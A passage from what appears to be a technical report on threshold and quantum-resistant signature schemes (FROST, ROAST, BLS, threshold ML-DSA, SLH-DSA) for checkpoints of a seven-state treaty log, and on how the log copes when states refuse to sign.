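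Larger groups could use newer variants that avoid the new assumption. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-round variant that also reaches level 4. Crites warns that some ways around the problem make it harder to identify who sent a bad signature share, which rival states would want to know. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round scheme that still identifies the sender.

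### What a coordinator can and cannot do

FROST's proofs hold even if the coordinator is dishonest and conspires with up to four parties in a 5-of-7 scheme. The coordinator never receives a secret, and the signers can send their messages over a public channel. If the coordinator shows different checkpoints to different signers, they compute different challenges and their signature shares don't combine into a valid signature.

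The coordinator decides who takes part. If A is the coordinator, it could choose A, C, D, E and F every hour and never invite B. The joint signature wouldn't show that B was missing. The coordinator could also delay a session or withhold the finished signature.

The signers can do without a coordinator if each sends its messages to all the others. With five signers, each round takes 20 short messages, and each signer can add up the signature shares itself. A signer can still ruin the session by sending different commitments to different signers, so each signer should sign every message it sends, which lets the others prove who cheated.

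Tracing a bad signature share is straightforward. If the finished signature fails, anyone who has the session's messages can test each share separately:

g^zᵢ = Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ · Yᵢ^(λᵢ·c)

Suppose party 2 in the small example sends 6 instead of 5. The total is then 9, and 2⁹ leaves 6 instead of 3, so the signature is invalid. The parties' public values are 2¹ = 2 and 2⁴ = 16, and the separate tests give the following results:

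- For party 1, 2³ = 8 and 16 · 2¹⁰ also leaves 8, so its share is good.
- For party 2, 2⁶ leaves 18, but 8 · 16⁻⁵ leaves 9, so its share is bad.

The test identifies which device to examine, but not whether party 2 cheated or its device broke. Checking the finished signature first saves work, because if it is valid, no separate tests are needed.

Silence is harder to trace because FROST cannot identify a party that never answers. In their work on digital currencies, Abdelrahman and colleagues point out that nobody can hold a signer accountable for failing to respond unless the system defines how long messages may take. A treaty could set a deadline of, say, 20 minutes past the hour, and the log could record who missed it. Diplomats would have to judge whether a party that keeps missing the deadline is doing so deliberately.

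### Finishing when some signers stay silent

FROST needs an answer from every signer on the session's list. If the coordinator picks signers A to E and E doesn't answer, it can't replace E with F, because the other signers' binding factors and the challenge depend on E's commitments. The coordinator has to start again with a new list.

Waiting for E could take forever, and giving up after a deadline could exclude an honest party with a slow connection. Trying every group of five at once would work but would take 21 sessions. ROAST, a procedure for running FROST, needs at most three. *ROAST* gives an example with 13 signers and a threshold of seven, where the procedure cuts the number of sessions from 1,716 to at most seven.

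The coordinator keeps a list of free signers, meaning those with no unanswered request from it. Whenever five are free, it starts a new session with them and takes them off the list. When a signer sends a valid signature share, it includes new nonce commitments, and the coordinator puts it back on the list. The coordinator never closes an unfinished session, since a late share may still complete it.

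Suppose E and G never send signature shares, although both sent nonce commitments at the start:

1. The coordinator starts the first session with A, B, C, D and E. F and G remain free.
2. A, B and C answer. With F and G, that makes five free signers, so the coordinator starts the second session without waiting for D and E.
3. D answers in the first session, which still lacks E's share. A, B, C and F answer in the second, which still lacks G's.
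4. A, B, C, D and F are now free. The coordinator starts the third session with them, and all five answer.

Each silent signer can stall only one session, because the coordinator doesn't invite it again until it answers. With n signers and a threshold of t, signing is possible only if at most n − t signers are silent. These can stall at most n − t sessions, so signing succeeds by session n − t + 1 at the latest. In a 5-of-7 scheme, that is the third session. If three signers are silent, the remaining four are too few to sign.

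All sessions must use the same checkpoint. A late answer may then produce a second valid signature on the same text, which is harmless. *ROAST* requires the underlying scheme to stay secure when several sessions are open and to identify bad signature shares, and FROST does both.

In the conference talk *ROAST*, Ruffing gave timings for an unoptimised prototype with the coordinator in San Francisco and the signers in Frankfurt. An 11-of-15 group finished in about a second, even when the failing signers worked together to disrupt as many sessions as possible. A 67-of-100 group took seven seconds. With seven states, signing speed would be limited by their networks and their checks on the log, not by ROAST.

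A dishonest coordinator could still stall the signing. Ruffing's remedy is to run n − t + 1 coordinators at once, again three here. A, B and F could each run one, and if no more than two parties cheat, at least one coordinator is honest. B's own coordinator would invite it to sign, so B could no longer be left out.

### A joint signature without nonces

Threshold BLS avoids most of these complications. Bellare, Crites and colleagues name BLS and FROST as the two representative schemes in which signers don't need to communicate with one another. Unlike FROST, BLS also needs no nonce round. Each signer hashes the checkpoint to a public value h and sends h^sᵢ to the coordinator. The coordinator raises each of these values to the power λᵢ and multiplies the results to get h^s.

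With the same toy key, suppose h is 8. Party 1 sends 8¹ = 8, and party 2 sends 8⁴, which leaves 2. The coordinator computes 8² · 2⁻¹, which leaves 9. This is correct, because 8⁹ also leaves 9. If party 2 had not responded, party 3, whose key share is 7, could have sent 8⁷, which leaves 12. Combining this with party 1's contribution also gives 9.

The coordinator therefore doesn't have to choose the signers in advance. It sends the checkpoint to all seven and combines the first five valid contributions, so it doesn't need ROAST. No nonce can repeat, and an attacker gains nothing from opening many sessions, because each checkpoint always gets the same answer.

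Readers verify the signature with a pairing, a function e that combines two values so that their exponents multiply. They check whether e(g, h^s) equals e(Y, h). Both sides equal e(g, h)^s, so the check succeeds without revealing s. Running the same check on a single contribution, with Yᵢ in place of Y, shows whether that contribution is bad.

Pairings need special mathematical groups, and an ordinary Ed25519 verifier can't compute them. If existing devices that check only Ed25519 must verify the joint signature, FROST is the natural choice. If the treaty parties are still designing those devices, BLS would make the hourly signing simpler and remove several ways for it to fail.

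### Twenty-four signatures a day

People can't usefully approve each of 8,760 checkpoints a year. An official would see a log size and a 44-character root hash, and couldn't tell a true root from a false one by looking. After a few weeks, most officials would approve whatever appeared.

Automated signing already protects valuable assets. When Ruffing and colleagues wrote their paper, the Liquid Network, a system connected to Bitcoin, kept its users' bitcoins in a shared wallet. Spending from it required signatures from 11 of 15 signers, who used automated software. Abdelrahman and colleagues likewise use dedicated machines that hold the key shares and sign on request, so a break-in at the payment processor doesn't expose the keys.

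A treaty signer could separate its machines in the same way. One computer would download the log and communicate with the other parties, while the signing device would accept only checkpoints and proofs. The signing device must verify the proofs itself, because otherwise a hacker who broke into the other computer could make the signing device sign anything without stealing the key share.

Staff would step in when something unusual happened:

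| Event | What the device does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| All checks pass | Signs | Nothing |
| A different root arrives for a size already signed | Refuses and saves the proposal | Send the evidence to all other parties |
| The consistency proof is missing or wrong | Refuses | Ask the operator for a correct proof |
| The time is wrong | Refuses | Compare clocks with other parties |
| The device restarts | Discards its nonces and waits | Confirm the last checkpoint it signed |
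| New software, keys or members | Waits | Check the change and approve it on the device's keypad |

The operator should sign its proposals too. Two signed proposals with different roots for the same log size would then prove that the operator had tried to create conflicting checkpoints, even if no signer had accepted the second.

False alarms could be few enough for staff to handle. If one checkpoint in a thousand failed a check because of a network fault or a slow clock, each party would get about nine false alarms a year. Staff could usually investigate each one before the next checkpoint was due.

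Staff should be able to stop the device but not make it sign a checkpoint that has failed a check. This limits what a bribed or frightened official can do, but it doesn't restrain the official's government, which owns the device and could replace its software.

The ceremony key, by contrast, signs only a few times a year, and each certificate it signs lists keys, dates and rules that people can read and compare with what their governments agreed. Delegates should therefore approve each of these signatures in person.

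## Choosing an algorithm that withstands quantum computers

Splitting a private key doesn't protect it against someone who can compute it from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do that for Ed25519 and other Schnorr signatures, and for BLS and RSA. Its owner could then sign any checkpoint without any of the key shares.

The risk of forgery grows as a record ages. An inspector might ask in 2045 what Laboratory P ran in 2027, and by then someone with a quantum computer could forge a checkpoint and backdate it to 2027.

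### Dated copies

If all seven parties save each checkpoint when it appears, and libraries and newspapers publish one every month, a later forger who can make valid signatures still can't change those copies. The root hashes in them remain useful because quantum computers are expected to weaken SHA-256 far less than they weaken today's signatures. A reader who trusts one saved root from 2030 can therefore check every earlier entry without relying on any old signature.

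If A and B produce different roots for the same date, the signatures can no longer show which root is genuine. The reader has to check what C to G and outside archives saved. The most useful copies are those that left the parties' control before the algorithm failed.

The parties can also sign the latest checkpoint with a new algorithm. As with the checkpoints signed at ceremonies, one new signature protects everything logged before it. The parties have to do this before anyone breaks the old algorithm, and a state that broke it secretly would have good reason to hide that.

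Saved copies of old checkpoints don't protect new ones. Anyone who can break the signature algorithm can forge new checkpoints as well as old ones, and a monitoring device that stores only a public key has no saved copies to check against.

### The American warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not named the algorithms.

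The National Security Agency (NSA) published a list of algorithms that operators of classified systems should look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the list includes Ed25519, most small elliptic curves and pairing-based schemes such as BLS, but not RSA. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. He also suspects that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

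In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified larger curves and RSA keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed and advises people to assume that RSA is affected as well.

The security of both FROST with Ed25519 and threshold BLS is thus in doubt. RFC 9591 also defines FROST for a larger curve, Ed448, which might survive an attack on 256-bit curves but not a quantum computer. Whether Valsorda or Hurst is right, a record meant to last for decades shouldn't start with either curve as its only protection.

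The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US agency NIST has standardised. Porechna cites a June 2026 executive order that requires important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

### Why Schnorr signatures split easily and ML-DSA does not

FROST simply adds up the signers' contributions. Any total is acceptable, so it doesn't matter how large the shares or Shamir's factors are.

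ML-DSA looks similar at first. The private key includes a list of small numbers, s, and everyone knows a table of numbers, A. Leaving out some details, a signer does the following:

1. It picks a list y of random numbers within a fixed range and calculates w = A·y.
2. It rounds w and hashes the result with the message to get the challenge c.
3. It calculates a candidate, z = y + c·s.
4. It discards the candidate and starts again if any number in z is too large, or if a similar test on the rounding fails.

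The last step keeps the key secret. Suppose y is a whole number from −10 to 10, and c·s is from −2 to 2. If the signer published z = 12, everyone would know that c·s was 2. The signer therefore publishes z only if z is from −8 to 8, and otherwise tries again. Each of those 17 values is equally likely whatever c·s is, so z reveals nothing about the key. ML-DSA-44 tests 2,048 numbers this way and needs 4.25 attempts on average.

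A single signer can privately check a candidate response z and discard it if necessary. Rival states sharing a key must decide together whether to reject z, without anyone seeing a rejected value. They must also keep z small, even though the factors used to combine Shamir shares can make small shares huge.

### Two ways to split an ML-DSA key

Two papers at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 solve these problems differently, and both produce signatures that ordinary ML-DSA software accepts.

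*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, avoids Shamir's factors by making the private key a sum of small pieces, each copied to several parties. A 5-of-7 key would have 35 pieces, one for each possible group of three parties. Any five signers hold every piece between them, because only two parties are absent and each piece has three holders. Any four conspirators lack the piece held only by the other three parties.

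The five signers divide the 35 pieces, seven each. Each signer makes a contribution from its pieces, tests it in private and releases it only if it passes. An attempt succeeds only if all five contributions pass, so the signers run several attempts in parallel. A batch of attempts takes three rounds of messages and succeeds about half the time, so a signature takes about six rounds on average.

Network traffic limits the number of parties. The researchers give full parameters for up to six. Each party in a 5-of-6 group sends 525 kilobytes per batch. They estimate that this would rise to as much as about 6 megabytes with seven parties and 70 megabytes with eight. At 6 megabytes, hourly signing would require each treaty party to transfer about 105 gigabytes a year, which a government can easily handle. In one test, a 4-of-6 group with signers in Taipei, Virginia and London completed a batch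 in 0.75 seconds.

Celi and colleagues also recommend their scheme for Tor's directory, which about ten servers sign every hour. This recommendation seems optimistic for a majority threshold, given how fast the traffic grows. Seven states are near the practical limit.

The both-rivals rule might be more efficient than a plain 5-of-7 threshold because it would use 12 pieces instead of 35: one held by A, one held by B, and ten shared among the other five parties. But the paper covers only plain thresholds, so this version would need its own parameters and security proof.

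*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) keeps Shamir's method and tests the candidate while it is still split. The parties use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate with split numbers and reveal only the result. They learn whether z passed and put it together only if it did. They don't learn which number was too large, because that could help an attacker recover the key.

Hashing a split number would take millions of operations, so the parties reveal the rounded w and hash it normally. They reveal it for failed attempts too. Bienstock and colleagues add a little random noise to w, which lets them prove that revealing its rounded value is safe.

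| | Celi and colleagues | Bienstock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Up to 6, or slightly more at much higher cost | Any |
| Conspirators needed to forge if five parties can sign | 5 | 3 |
| Rounds per attempt | 3 | 16 or 29, after about 86 to 108 in preparation |
| Traffic per party, seven parties | Up to about 6 MB | 0.47 or 0.31 MB, after 15.9 MB in preparation |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | About 50% | About 24% |

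*Quorus* works for any number of parties, and with seven, each signing attempt takes only about 9 milliseconds of computing, not counting preparation or network delays. But it assumes that most of the signers are honest. If five parties are enough to sign, any three can pool their shares and recover the key. Even if all seven had to sign, four could recover it. Forgery would require five conspirators only if nine parties had to sign. That rules out *Quorus* for this treaty, whereas the scheme by Celi and colleagues keeps the 5-of-7 threshold.

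With either scheme, the parties should use quantum-resistant encryption when they send key shares to one another. Otherwise, an eavesdropper who recorded the messages might later assemble a key that is still in use.

Neither scheme is a standard yet. NIST has invited submissions of threshold schemes, and Bienstock and colleagues (2026) published a preview of theirs in January. A week later, del Pino, Celi and colleagues presented their scheme at a NIST workshop (*Mithril*, 2026). *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Silence Laboratories, builds on the work of Celi and colleagues.

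### Lattice schemes with their own signature format

ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Other lattice schemes are easier to split among several signers because their designers gave up compatibility with ML-DSA. Many build on Raccoon, which hides the key behind more random noise and so doesn't need to reject candidate signatures.

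Threshold Raccoon supports up to 1,024 parties in three rounds, with about 40 kilobytes of traffic per party, according to the comparison by Bienstock and colleagues. Its signatures are about 12 kilobytes, five times the size of ML-DSA-44's. A scheme by del Pino and Niot supports up to eight parties in two rounds, and its signatures are 2.7 kilobytes. It would fit a seven-party log well, but every reader would need special software, which defeats the main purpose of a joint signature.

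*LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, November 2026) addresses sabotage. Unlike FROST, many lattice schemes need extra proofs or another round of messages to identify who sent a bad contribution. *LaTSEC* gives each party one small share and a matching public value, so anyone can test that party's contribution directly.

A treaty couldn't use *LaTSEC* as it stands, because the scheme needs a trusted dealer and has parameters only for 40 and 60 parties. With 60 parties, at least 46 must take part in signing, but the security proof covers at most six colluding parties. The signatures are about 43 kilobytes.

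### Why hash-based signatures resist splitting

Hash-based signatures rely only on a hash function. In the simplest version, the signer makes two secret random strings for each bit of the message's hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of all the strings. To sign, the signer reveals the string that matches each bit. Anyone can hash the revealed strings and compare the results with the published list. The signer can use each set of strings for only one message, so practical schemes such as SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, combine many sets under one public key.

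Seven parties could split a secret string into seven pieces, but they couldn't publish its hash without somebody knowing the whole string. Parties can combine their Schnorr public keys by multiplying them, but hash functions don't preserve this kind of algebraic relationship, which is part of what makes them secure.

Porechna cites a proof by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that no threshold protocol can avoid this while treating the hash function as a black box. The parties would have to compute the hash jointly, step by step, which takes a great deal of computation. She also describes distributed versions by Kelsey, Lang and Lucks, which need either a trusted setup or a large body of shared data. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should run the setup.

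None of this matters if each party signs with its own SLH-DSA key.

### What the lattice results of November 2026 changed

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far from breaking ML-DSA. Against ML-DSA-44, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while older attacks, themselves impractical, need vastly fewer.

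As the blocks that make up a lattice get larger, the computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly than the computation needed for earlier attacks. ML-DSA, however, keeps its blocks at size 256 and reaches higher security levels by using more of them. CIRG expects improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will make ML-DSA itself easier to break.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) finds that lattice cryptography is not broken. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It urged organisations to adopt them much faster.

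CIRG also advises people to continue moving to quantum-resistant algorithms, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace. An AI-assisted attack described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) supports the last recommendation. It significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, before anyone had put it into production. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers the ability to switch algorithms a better sign of readiness than faith in any one of them.

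### Four choices for seven parties

The table is based on five parties signing each checkpoint. The separate signatures use ML-DSA-87, the ML-DSA version with the highest security level, and the last row adds the smallest standard form of SLH-DSA.

| Choice | Signatures per checkpoint | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST now, replaced later | 64 bytes | Existing devices can verify it | Ed25519 may already be weak |
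| Threshold ML-DSA | 2,420 bytes | One standard quantum-resistant signature | New, and near its limit at seven parties |
| Separate ML-DSA signatures | 23 kilobytes | Ready to use, and names the signers | Readers must count signatures |
| Separate ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures | 62 kilobytes | A forger must break both | More software to maintain |

Using FROST with a plan to replace it later was reasonable until recently. After the NSA's warning, it makes sense only for devices already in place that cannot verify any other type of signature. The parties would also have to replace those devices before anyone could forge checkpoints, and they might get no warning that forgery was about to become possible.

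Threshold ML-DSA is the natural successor for devices that can check only one signature. New devices probably don't need it, because seven ML-DSA-87 public keys take up about 18 kilobytes, and a device designed for the treaty could store them all and count the valid signatures itself.

Separate ML-DSA signatures also let parties change algorithms one at a time, since readers can check each signature under its owner's current scheme. This temporarily weakens the quorum, because an attacker who breaks Ed25519 while A and B still use it can forge their two signatures and needs only three conspirators instead of five. Readers should therefore stop counting Ed25519 signatures by a fixed date.

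Signing with two algorithms protects against faulty software as well as new mathematical attacks. According to *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein exploited two types of programming error in ML-DSA software to recover private keys. He estimates that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries will have severe flaws when first released, and recommends pairing ML-DSA with Ed25519.

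For a treaty log, SLH-DSA now looks like a better choice than Ed25519 for the second signature. It relies on a hash function, as the log already does, so it adds little new mathematical risk. Log readers must require both signatures from each party, because accepting either one alone would let a forger attack the weaker one. The larger signatures would take up about 550 megabytes a year.

That is a small burden for a record meant to last decades, so the pair is the best choice for a new log. It suits the ceremony key even better, because that key signs only a few times a year and can appoint new signers. If seven parties can't agree to maintain both schemes for hourly signing, they could use ML-DSA alone for checkpoints and both for certificates.

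ICANN, by contrast, plans to move the DNS root key from RSA to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme that a quantum computer could also break. ECDSA suits the root better than it would suit a treaty log, because its short signatures fit into small DNS packets and root signatures expire within weeks. But DNSSEC usually uses ECDSA with P-256, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right, ICANN may have to choose another algorithm before it makes the change.

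## When states refuse to sign

Whatever algorithm the treaty uses, a checkpoint appears only if five governments let their devices sign it. A party's signature may be missing because the party has lost power, disputes the log, or wants something from the others. The remaining parties have to work out which, since a rule that works well for power cuts can be dangerous in a dispute.

### Ways of being absent

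| Case | What the absent party does | What the others see |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Loses its device or its connection | No contribution, and usually a call from its staff |
| Silent absence | Switches its device off and gives no reason | No contribution |
| Stated objection | Sends a signed message that names the checkpoint and the fault | A reason, which they can sometimes check |
| Bargaining | Withholds its contribution until it gets something | A demand, perhaps about trade or a war |
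| Boycott | Signs every hour but sends nobody to the key ceremony | Nothing unusual until the operating keys' certificates run out |
| Withdrawal | Gives formal notice under the treaty | A date on which it will stop signing |

One case can turn into another. State A could spend a week calling its silence an outage, then complain about an entry, then ask for a concession on chip exports.

Russia gave two explanations when monitoring stations on its territory stopped sending data in August 2019, after an explosion at one of its missile test sites. Russia hosts seven stations that detect radioactive particles, as part of a worldwide network run by the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that some of the seven stopped transmitting two days after the blast, and that only two were still transmitting by August 13.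 Russian officials told the organisation about "communication and network issues". On August 20, when two more stations were back, a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

Analysts suspected tampering because Russia operates the stations itself, as Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) noted. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. That all but rules out five separate breakdowns, but not a single fault in a network that all five shared, which is roughly Russia's explanation. The timing, just after a nearby nuclear accident, is stronger evidence of tampering, but it isn't proof.

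Software can't tell whether a state that hasn't signed is refusing or has a connection problem. *PeerReview* (2007), which describes a system for catching faulty computers on a network, explains that a computer that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one can only be suspected, because lost or delayed messages would make an honest computer look the same. A suspected computer can clear itself by answering.

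Treaty parties could use the same test. If A misses a deadline, each of the other six sends A the proposed checkpoint, both online and through A's embassy. This also protects A from an operator who never sends it the proposal and then reports it as silent. If A still doesn't sign, the network isn't the cause. A's device may be broken, but its government can still send a signed note explaining the problem. If no note arrives within a day or so, the others can reasonably treat the silence as a decision not to sign.

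### From seven signers to four

Suppose A stops signing because of a trade dispute. Its refusal has little effect on the log, because any five of the other six parties can still produce a checkpoint. If each is available 95% of the time, 96.7% of attempts succeed, so the log misses about one checkpoint every 30 hours.

On Thursday B stops signing too. It has no complaint about the log, but it won't keep supplying signatures that its rival withholds. C, D, E, F and G must now all sign every time, so the success rate falls to 77.4% and the log misses five or six checkpoints a day. Any one of these five parties can also stop the log alone, even G, whose signature hardly mattered on Sunday. G makes a demand, the others reject it, and G switches off its device. That leaves four parties, too few to sign a checkpoint.

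The other quorum rules would have failed sooner. The both-rivals rule would have stopped the log on Monday, and the one-rival rule on Thursday.

B's reaction has a precedent in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In early February 2023, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it would be wrong to make concessions on the treaty "until Washington reviews its hostile policy towards Russia", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. President Putin suspended the treaty on February 21, although the Association's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension* notes that the treaty has no clause allowing suspension. Russia promised to respect the weapons limits and keep announcing missile launches, but ended inspections and data exchanges, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

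In March the United States began withholding its own data and notifications in response to Russia's suspension weeks earlier, as Lawfare recounts. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls these steps lawful countermeasures and Russia's suspension "legally invalid", but that judgment had not reversed the suspension.

New START had only two parties, so it can't show whether C to G would carry on without A and B. Russia hid facts about its weapons by ending inspections. The Arms Control Association reported that even before the suspension, the lack of inspections had left the United States unable to confirm that Russia stayed within its warhead limit throughout 2022. By contrast, a party that refuses to sign a checkpoint hides nothing as long as its laboratories keep sending entries. If the laboratories also stop,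 the other parties lose the information in those entries, which is a much greater loss than the signature.

The treaty should define suspension in advance, since a state may prefer suspension to leaving. In particular, it should specify whether a suspended party still counts as one of the seven.

### What continues during a stall

After G drops out, laboratories can still send entries, and the operator can still hash them into the tree. The last signed checkpoint remains valid, so anyone can prove that an entry it covers is in the log. But no quorum has signed a checkpoint covering the entries that arrive later. If the stall lasts 12 days, the operator has up to 12 days to edit the first of them. The next full checkpoint will cover whatever the log contains by then, without showing whether anybody changed those entries.

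The four remaining parties can't use a joint key to produce anything a reader would recognise as a partial signature, but if each party signs separately, a reader sees four valid signatures and knows exactly how many are missing.

Monitoring devices should keep working during a stall. If they shut down a data center whenever checkpoints stop, any three parties can disable everyone's data centers by refusing to sign, and those parties will demand more in return for signing.

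The table compares six ways to cope with missing signers.

| Remedy | Extortion | Forgery | Deliberately caused outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quorum in an emergency | Blocking takes four parties instead of three | Four parties can forge | An attacker may create the emergency |
| Automatic reduction after a deadline | Refusers lose their leverage | Easier with every party that drops out | Pays the attacker directly |
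| Alternates | No help if the government itself refuses | A spare device may sign a second version | Strong protection |
| Provisional checkpoints | Refusing achieves less | A false one still lacks a quorum | The remaining parties can preserve evidence |
| Written objections | Demands become visible | An honest dissenter gets a hearing | Easier to tell from refusals |
| Certificates issued in advance | Boycotts take longer to work | Stolen operating keys stay useful longer | The log survives a missed ceremony |

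### Provisional checkpoints

C, D, E and F could each sign the current root with their own keys and publish it as a provisional checkpoint, marked with four of seven signatures. The checkpoint wouldn't satisfy the quorum rule, but it would prove what those four governments saw at that hour. If the operator later changed an entry, the change would contradict four signed statements.

A provisional checkpoint can also constrain the next full one. Any quorum of five must include at least two of the four provisional signers. If their devices treat the provisional root like any other root they have signed, they will refuse to sign a history that contradicts it. A dishonest operator would then need the cooperation of at least two of these signers, or control of their devices, to get such a history signed.

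This protection creates a new way to jam the log. Suppose the operator shows one version to C, D, E and F and another to A, B and G, and all seven sign what they see. Neither version has five signatures, and every device will refuse to sign the other version. The same thing can happen in ordinary signing, since each device saves a root before releasing its contribution. No hourly rule can resolve this deadlock, even if all seven parties want to continue.

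To restart the log, delegates would have to meet, compare the versions and choose one. They could use the ceremony key to sign an instruction that releases the devices committed to the other version. Both roots should go into the log as entries, so that later readers can recognise the abandoned version.

Provisional checkpoints weaken a refusing state's bargaining position because the log keeps most of its value without that state's signature. The political risk is that after six months without a full checkpoint, inspectors and courts may start treating four signatures as enough, which would change the treaty's quorum without anyone agreeing to it. A treaty could guard against this by barring any penalty based only on a provisional checkpoint.

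### A lower quorum for emergencies

The parties might instead agree that any four of the seven can restart the log with their signatures once it has stalled for three days. But with a threshold of four, a single party that signs twice is enough to create conflicting checkpoints.

A joint key makes this harder to arrange. The four remaining parties can't lower the threshold after the stall begins, because issuing new shares takes five parties, just as signing does. The parties would need to create a second key, split 4-of-7, at the start. The mathematics wouldn't restrict that key to emergencies, so any four parties could use it at any time.

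Readers' software could reject emergency signatures unless the log had stalled, but a reader who arrives years later can't easily check whether it did. Four conspirators could hide the regular checkpoints for those three days and present their own version as the emergency checkpoint. The majority extension proposed for AI chip rules is safer because it only prolongs a rule that every approver once signed, whereas an emergency checkpoint covers new entries.

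### Why dropping silent parties rewards silencing them

Another option is to stop counting a party that has been silent for a fixed time. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, does this gradually. Computers called validators vote on the network's history, with votes weighted by the money each has deposited. History becomes final when validators with more than two thirds of the deposits agree on it.

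If nothing becomes final for four rounds, about 26 minutes in all, an "inactivity leak" begins. Absent validators lose part of their deposits, and so part of their votes, until those still taking part have two thirds. The loss accelerates. After t rounds, an absent validator has this fraction of its deposit left:

e^(−t² / 2²⁵)

After 4,685 rounds, or about three weeks, the deposit has fallen by nearly half, and the network ejects the validator. Ethereum's first inactivity leak happened in May 2023. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) gives such rules a firmer theoretical basis by studying when a group can identify who caused a stall.

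*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) analyzes what happens if a network failure splits Ethereum's validators into two equal halves. Each half sees the other as absent and, after about three weeks, has ejected it. Both halves then declare their own version of history final, and the two versions can't be reconciled under the protocol, even though no validator has cheated.

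Attackers who can vote on both sides make this happen sooner, in about two weeks if they hold 20% of the deposits and about two days if they hold 33%. They can also avoid doing anything punishable by voting on each side in alternate rounds, which takes about two and a half days with 33%. Pavloff and colleagues consider these attacks unlikely in practice, mainly because the split has to last so long. Governments can refuse to cooperate for months, so a treaty's designers can't assume that a split will be short.

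Suppose the treaty drops any party that has been silent for three days and requires five sevenths of the rest to sign, rounded up:

| Parties still counted | Signatures required |
|---|---|
| 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 |

C, D and E want to publish a false history. Under the plain 5-of-7 threshold, they need two more conspirators. Under the new rule, they can instead cut the power to the signers of A, B and F for three days, without bribing anyone or stealing a key. The rule then requires only three signatures from the four remaining parties, so G can't stop them. Under the plain threshold, the same power cut would only have caused delay.

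An accidental break in a link could also do damage. If it separates A, C and D from the other four parties, each side will drop the other after three days. The two sides can then sign different checkpoints without any party signing both. Under the plain threshold, neither side could have signed. While the link is down, the treaty can guarantee that the log keeps growing or that it has only one version, but not both.

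The parties could require a human decision before dropping anyone. If that decision needs five signatures, it is safe, but a group of four cannot make it. If it needs fewer, it has the same weakness as an emergency quorum.

### Deliberate outages and spare signers

An attacker can silence signers with little effort. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, showed on a simulated network that a well-timed five-minute attack on five of Tor's nine directory authorities blocks that hour's directory. Tor users reject directories more than three hours old, so several failures in a row would shut the network down. In January 2021, a flood of requests stopped the authorities from producing a new directory for several hours.

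Luo and colleagues explain that longer deadlines don't help because the attacker can prolong the attack. They propose a protocol that finishes as soon as connections return. It tolerates only two faulty authorities out of nine, compared with four in theory for a protocol that relies on deadlines.

A 5-of-7 treaty log would stop if an attacker silenced three signers, one more than ROAST can work around. This would do less damage than a similar outage in Tor, because old checkpoints don't expire. It would still help an operator who wants time to edit recent entries. Provisional checkpoints make an outage less useful to that operator, because each party that stays online can keep evidence of what the log contained.

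Each party can reduce outages by keeping a spare device in another city. If each device independently works 95% of the time, at least one of the two works 99.75% of the time. In the week when A and B both refuse, C to G would then succeed in 98.8% of attempts instead of 77.4%. The spare must use a different power supply and network, or one attack will disable both devices.

If one party had two active devices, the operator could send a different version of the log to each, and the party would sign conflicting checkpoints without knowing it. Staff should therefore switch off the main device and load its last signed checkpoint into the spare before the spare signs anything.

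A's alternate should also answer to A's government. If a neutral state signed whenever A was silent, anyone who preferred that state's judgment to A's would have a reason to silence A. A neutral alternate would also let the log continue when A refuses to sign, which is a problem if the dispute is about whether A's refusal was justified.

### Making a refuser give its reasons

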